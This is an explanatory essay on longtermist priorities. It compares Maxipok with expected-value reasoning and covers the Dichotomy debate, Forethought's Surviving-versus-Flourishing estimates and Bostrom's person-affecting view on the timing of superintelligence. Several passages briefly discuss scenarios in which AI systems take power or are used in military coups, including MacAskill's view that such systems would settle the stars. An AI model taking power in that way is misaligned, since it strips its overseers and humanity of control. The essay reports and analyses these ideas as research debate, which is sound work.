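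The main example shows how Maxipok can conflict with maximising expected value. In it, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without it is worth 100 when humanity survives, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Expected value falls from 99 to 95, yet Maxipok recommends the world government.

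This example does not depend on the comparative measure, because the future without a world government has a value of 100 whether that is 80% of the best attainable or one part in 10²². Someone who uses the absolute measure and cares how good the future is should also reject the government.

The example depends on the danger passing. If the same 1% risk returned every century, the chance of getting through six centuries without a world government would be about 94%, and the government's certain 95 would be slightly better.

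Maxipok would still be a good guide if the possible futures fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near some high value, and no action could move the future anywhere else. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. If it is true, improving a future within its cluster achieves little, and nearly all the gains come from moving it from the low cluster to the high one.

One argument for Dichotomy is an analogy with objects near a planet. An object that comes close enough falls into orbit or hits the surface. Similarly, perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controls everything might learn what is valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

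People might also become better by becoming richer. Most people want only so much for themselves, so once they are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good could guide most of their spending. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this would be enough. Some people might want to collect as many galaxies as they can. If many people each want to be the richest in the world, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might sincerely try to do good by filling the universe with temples to their god.

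A low ceiling on value could also produce two clusters, but only if it is low enough for most surviving futures to get close to it and high enough that the present world is not already there.

The last argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they reject one common reason for believing it, which is that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. That fact is weak evidence about the arrangements people are likely to choose. General Motors makes cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

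Even if the best use of space is vastly better than any other, different groups may end up with different parts of it. If a third of the galaxies go to people who find the best use and the remaining galaxies produce almost nothing, the future achieves about a third of the possible value. A small change in how the galaxies are divided would then change the future's value only slightly, which Dichotomy rules out. MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone unsure whether futures form two clusters or spread out evenly should expect a mixture of the two, unless the stakes are much higher if futures form two clusters.

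### Whether smaller changes last

Another possible defence of maxipok is that perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over millions of years, and only extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Preventing an AI takeover would then lose its priority, because a civilisation run by AI systems would still be descended from ours.

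They also think that lasting changes are at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, might enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. The distances between stars may make a settled star system very hard to conquer, so whoever arrives first could keep it. Earlier events could matter just as much. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and have AGI before those years are over.

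MacAskill and Assadi therefore propose working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks, but also deciding the rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing up space. None of this shows that people can predict which changes will be improvements, and harmful changes could also be permanent.

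### What defenders of Maxipok replied

Bostrom described Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objected to calling it "false". A rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer, and he thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. He thinks showing that better actions exist is not enough without practical guidance for finding them and an argument that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed Maxipok.

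Cotton-Barratt also found strong Dichotomy implausible and suggested a weaker version. He finds it plausible that most things that could be locked in and would predictably harm the long-term future would leave humanity with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those would be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already recommend preventing them. The world government reduces that value by only 5%, so it would be an exception. In practice, the two sides disagree about how common such exceptions are, and neither has much evidence.

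Another reader thought Maxipok was easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. This is a serious difficulty for anyone with a particular ideal future in mind. It is less serious for some of the measures MacAskill and Assadi suggest, such as postponing the division of space, because countries can agree to a delay without agreeing on what should happen afterwards.

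### When success is very fragile

The ratio of potential gains is enormous when F is tiny. In the comments on *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, Carl Shulman argued that such a low value is a reason to focus elsewhere. If the value of the future is the product of many factors, and people will get most of them wrong, fixing one will not help much. For example, ten factors at 0.1 each give a value of 10⁻¹⁰. Perfecting one of them raises this to 10⁻⁹, which is ten times higher but still close to zero.

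Far more is at stake in worlds where people reliably get things right, perhaps because they reason better, bargain better and are much richer. Suppose we are equally likely to live in the fragile world just described or in one where humanity will reach the best feasible future unless something disrupts it. A tenfold improvement in the fragile world adds about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to expected value. Cutting the risk of disruption in the other world by one in a million adds 5 × 10⁻⁷, over a thousand times as much. Shulman's example of such a disruption is a permanent dictatorship that does crazy things.

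MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He accepted Shulman's point for a hundred factors but thought it might not hold for five. Five factors at 0.5 each multiply to about 0.03, and perfecting one of them doubles that to 0.06. People could also concentrate on worlds where society has got everything right except one thing, or find ways to improve all the factors together. Raising all five from 0.5 to 0.6 gives about 0.08. With a hundred factors, the same change multiplies the value by about 80 million, but the result is still below 10⁻²².

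He also thinks Shulman's argument depends on why success might come easily. In his view, it works if future people are likely to work out what is best and pursue it, but fails if success is easy only because value has a low ceiling, since percentages can't be compared across moral views.

### Whether anyone can improve F

MacAskill and Trammell write that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for research on AI safety without anyone's permission, but rights for AI systems and rules for space would usually need regulation, often international. Some people would oppose them out of self-interest. For example, an AI system with rights may be less useful to its owner.

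Another problem is that some of these issues will become urgent only after AI has advanced a long way, when much more AI labour will be available to work on them, and early work may turn out to be irrelevant. Forethought thinks this often justifies a large discount, though the expected value can be high even after a 90% discount. In August 2025, more than a year ago, it also warned that work in the most neglected areas might not bring benefits before superintelligence arrives, and thought such work looked better if artificial general intelligence was at least three years away.

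There are also reasons for hope. If each doubling of resources solves about 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. A problem ten times more tractable would be nearly solved after one doubling. Forethought infers that most problems that seem at all tractable fall within about a hundredfold range of tractability. It gives more weight to the history of AI safety. By 2025 dozens of organisations worked on AI safety or on reducing biological risks, although a decade earlier AI safety had seemed close to hopeless and MacAskill and Trammell had themselves been sceptical. They suggest starting with small versions of the later problems, such as who may mine asteroids, since the answer could set a precedent for who gets other stars.

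Forethought roughly guesses that Flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than Surviving, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. It treats neglectedness and tractability as cancelling out, which leaves Flourishing with a hundredfold advantage. But the paper concludes only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". This caution seems right, because one could easily justify changing any of these guesses by a factor of ten.

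How neglected each risk is may also be changing. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that longtermists have shifted their focus significantly over the last few years towards AI risks other than extinction. She suggests that they may be responding to more promising alignment research, faster AI progress and worries about how the United States is governed. But she sees plausible social explanations too, so she is unsure how much the shift should influence anyone else.

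### If people now alive count most

All these calculations count future people. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), Bostrom examines what would be best for people who already exist.

Delay can do great harm to people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would let everyone then living have a much longer life, waiting another year is worthwhile for people alive now only if it lowers the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. In a 2003 calculation that counted future people equally, Bostrom thought a reduction in risk of one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years.

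One critic replied that hardly anyone decides this way. The critic said people may care less about future generations than about those alive now, but they would still care about human extinction even if everyone alive lived happily to the end. The critic also complained that the paper moves from what the view implies to what people should do. Bostrom answered that his earlier papers took an impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without endorsing it. Another commenter thought people often justify building advanced AI in this way, which would make the view worth examining even if it is wrong.

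This view also changes F, because it doesn't count empty galaxies as a loss to anyone. For people alive today, a place in Common-sense utopia may therefore be close to the best they could get. If it gives them 95% of that best, the last row of the table applies, and removing the risk of an early death matters about five times as much as making the future perfect. F would be much lower if people alive today could live for millions of years or have experiences far better than any known now.

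Even without counting future people, the case for preventing catastrophe is strong. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. Forethought calculates that, by this standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. But concern for people alive today also favours work on problems other than survival. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse wrote that longtermism rarely determines which topics he thinks Forethought should study, because most of them could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

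### Work that both measures support

Many projects affect both survival and quality. In *jackva's quick takes*, the Forum user jackva saw little point in debating which matters more, because few projects clearly serve only one, and worried that such debates alienate people. In the *Discussion Thread* on the same question, one participant argued that reducing existential risk from AI is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. MacAskill has made a similar point. If AI systems took power, he expects them to settle the stars and, in most cases, the human species to continue, so he sees AI safety as a question of who guides the future.

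Preventing extreme concentration of power is probably the clearest case of work that both measures support. By the absolute measure, a permanent dictatorship is likely to be bad for the people living under it. By the comparative measure, it could lose most of the attainable value even if they live comfortably, because one person's mistakes or indifference would shape everything. Shulman also gives it as his example of a disaster that could ruin an otherwise excellent future, and in its worst forms it would count as an existential catastrophe under Maxipok. Many people already work against autocracy, but Forethought says that very few work on preventing AI-assisted military coups, and it thinks this work may be the most effective thing to do.

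The world government example shows that preventing extinction and preventing concentrated power can conflict, but often they don't. Better protection against engineered diseases saves lives without giving anyone permanent control, and it removes one reason for wanting a world government.

Both measures also favour choosing AI systems' values carefully. Forethought wants developers to choose values that would lead to a good future even if the developers lost control. If they kept control, the same systems could help people think through difficult moral questions. If AI systems turn out to be conscious, treating them well would prevent suffering that is bad in itself and might otherwise spread as widely as the systems do.

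Postponing irreversible decisions often does little harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests requiring countries to renew major treaties periodically and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. If the people of Common-sense utopia wanted a treaty to keep everyone in the solar system, they could give it an expiry date. Their own lives would be just as good, and their descendants could decide whether to stay.
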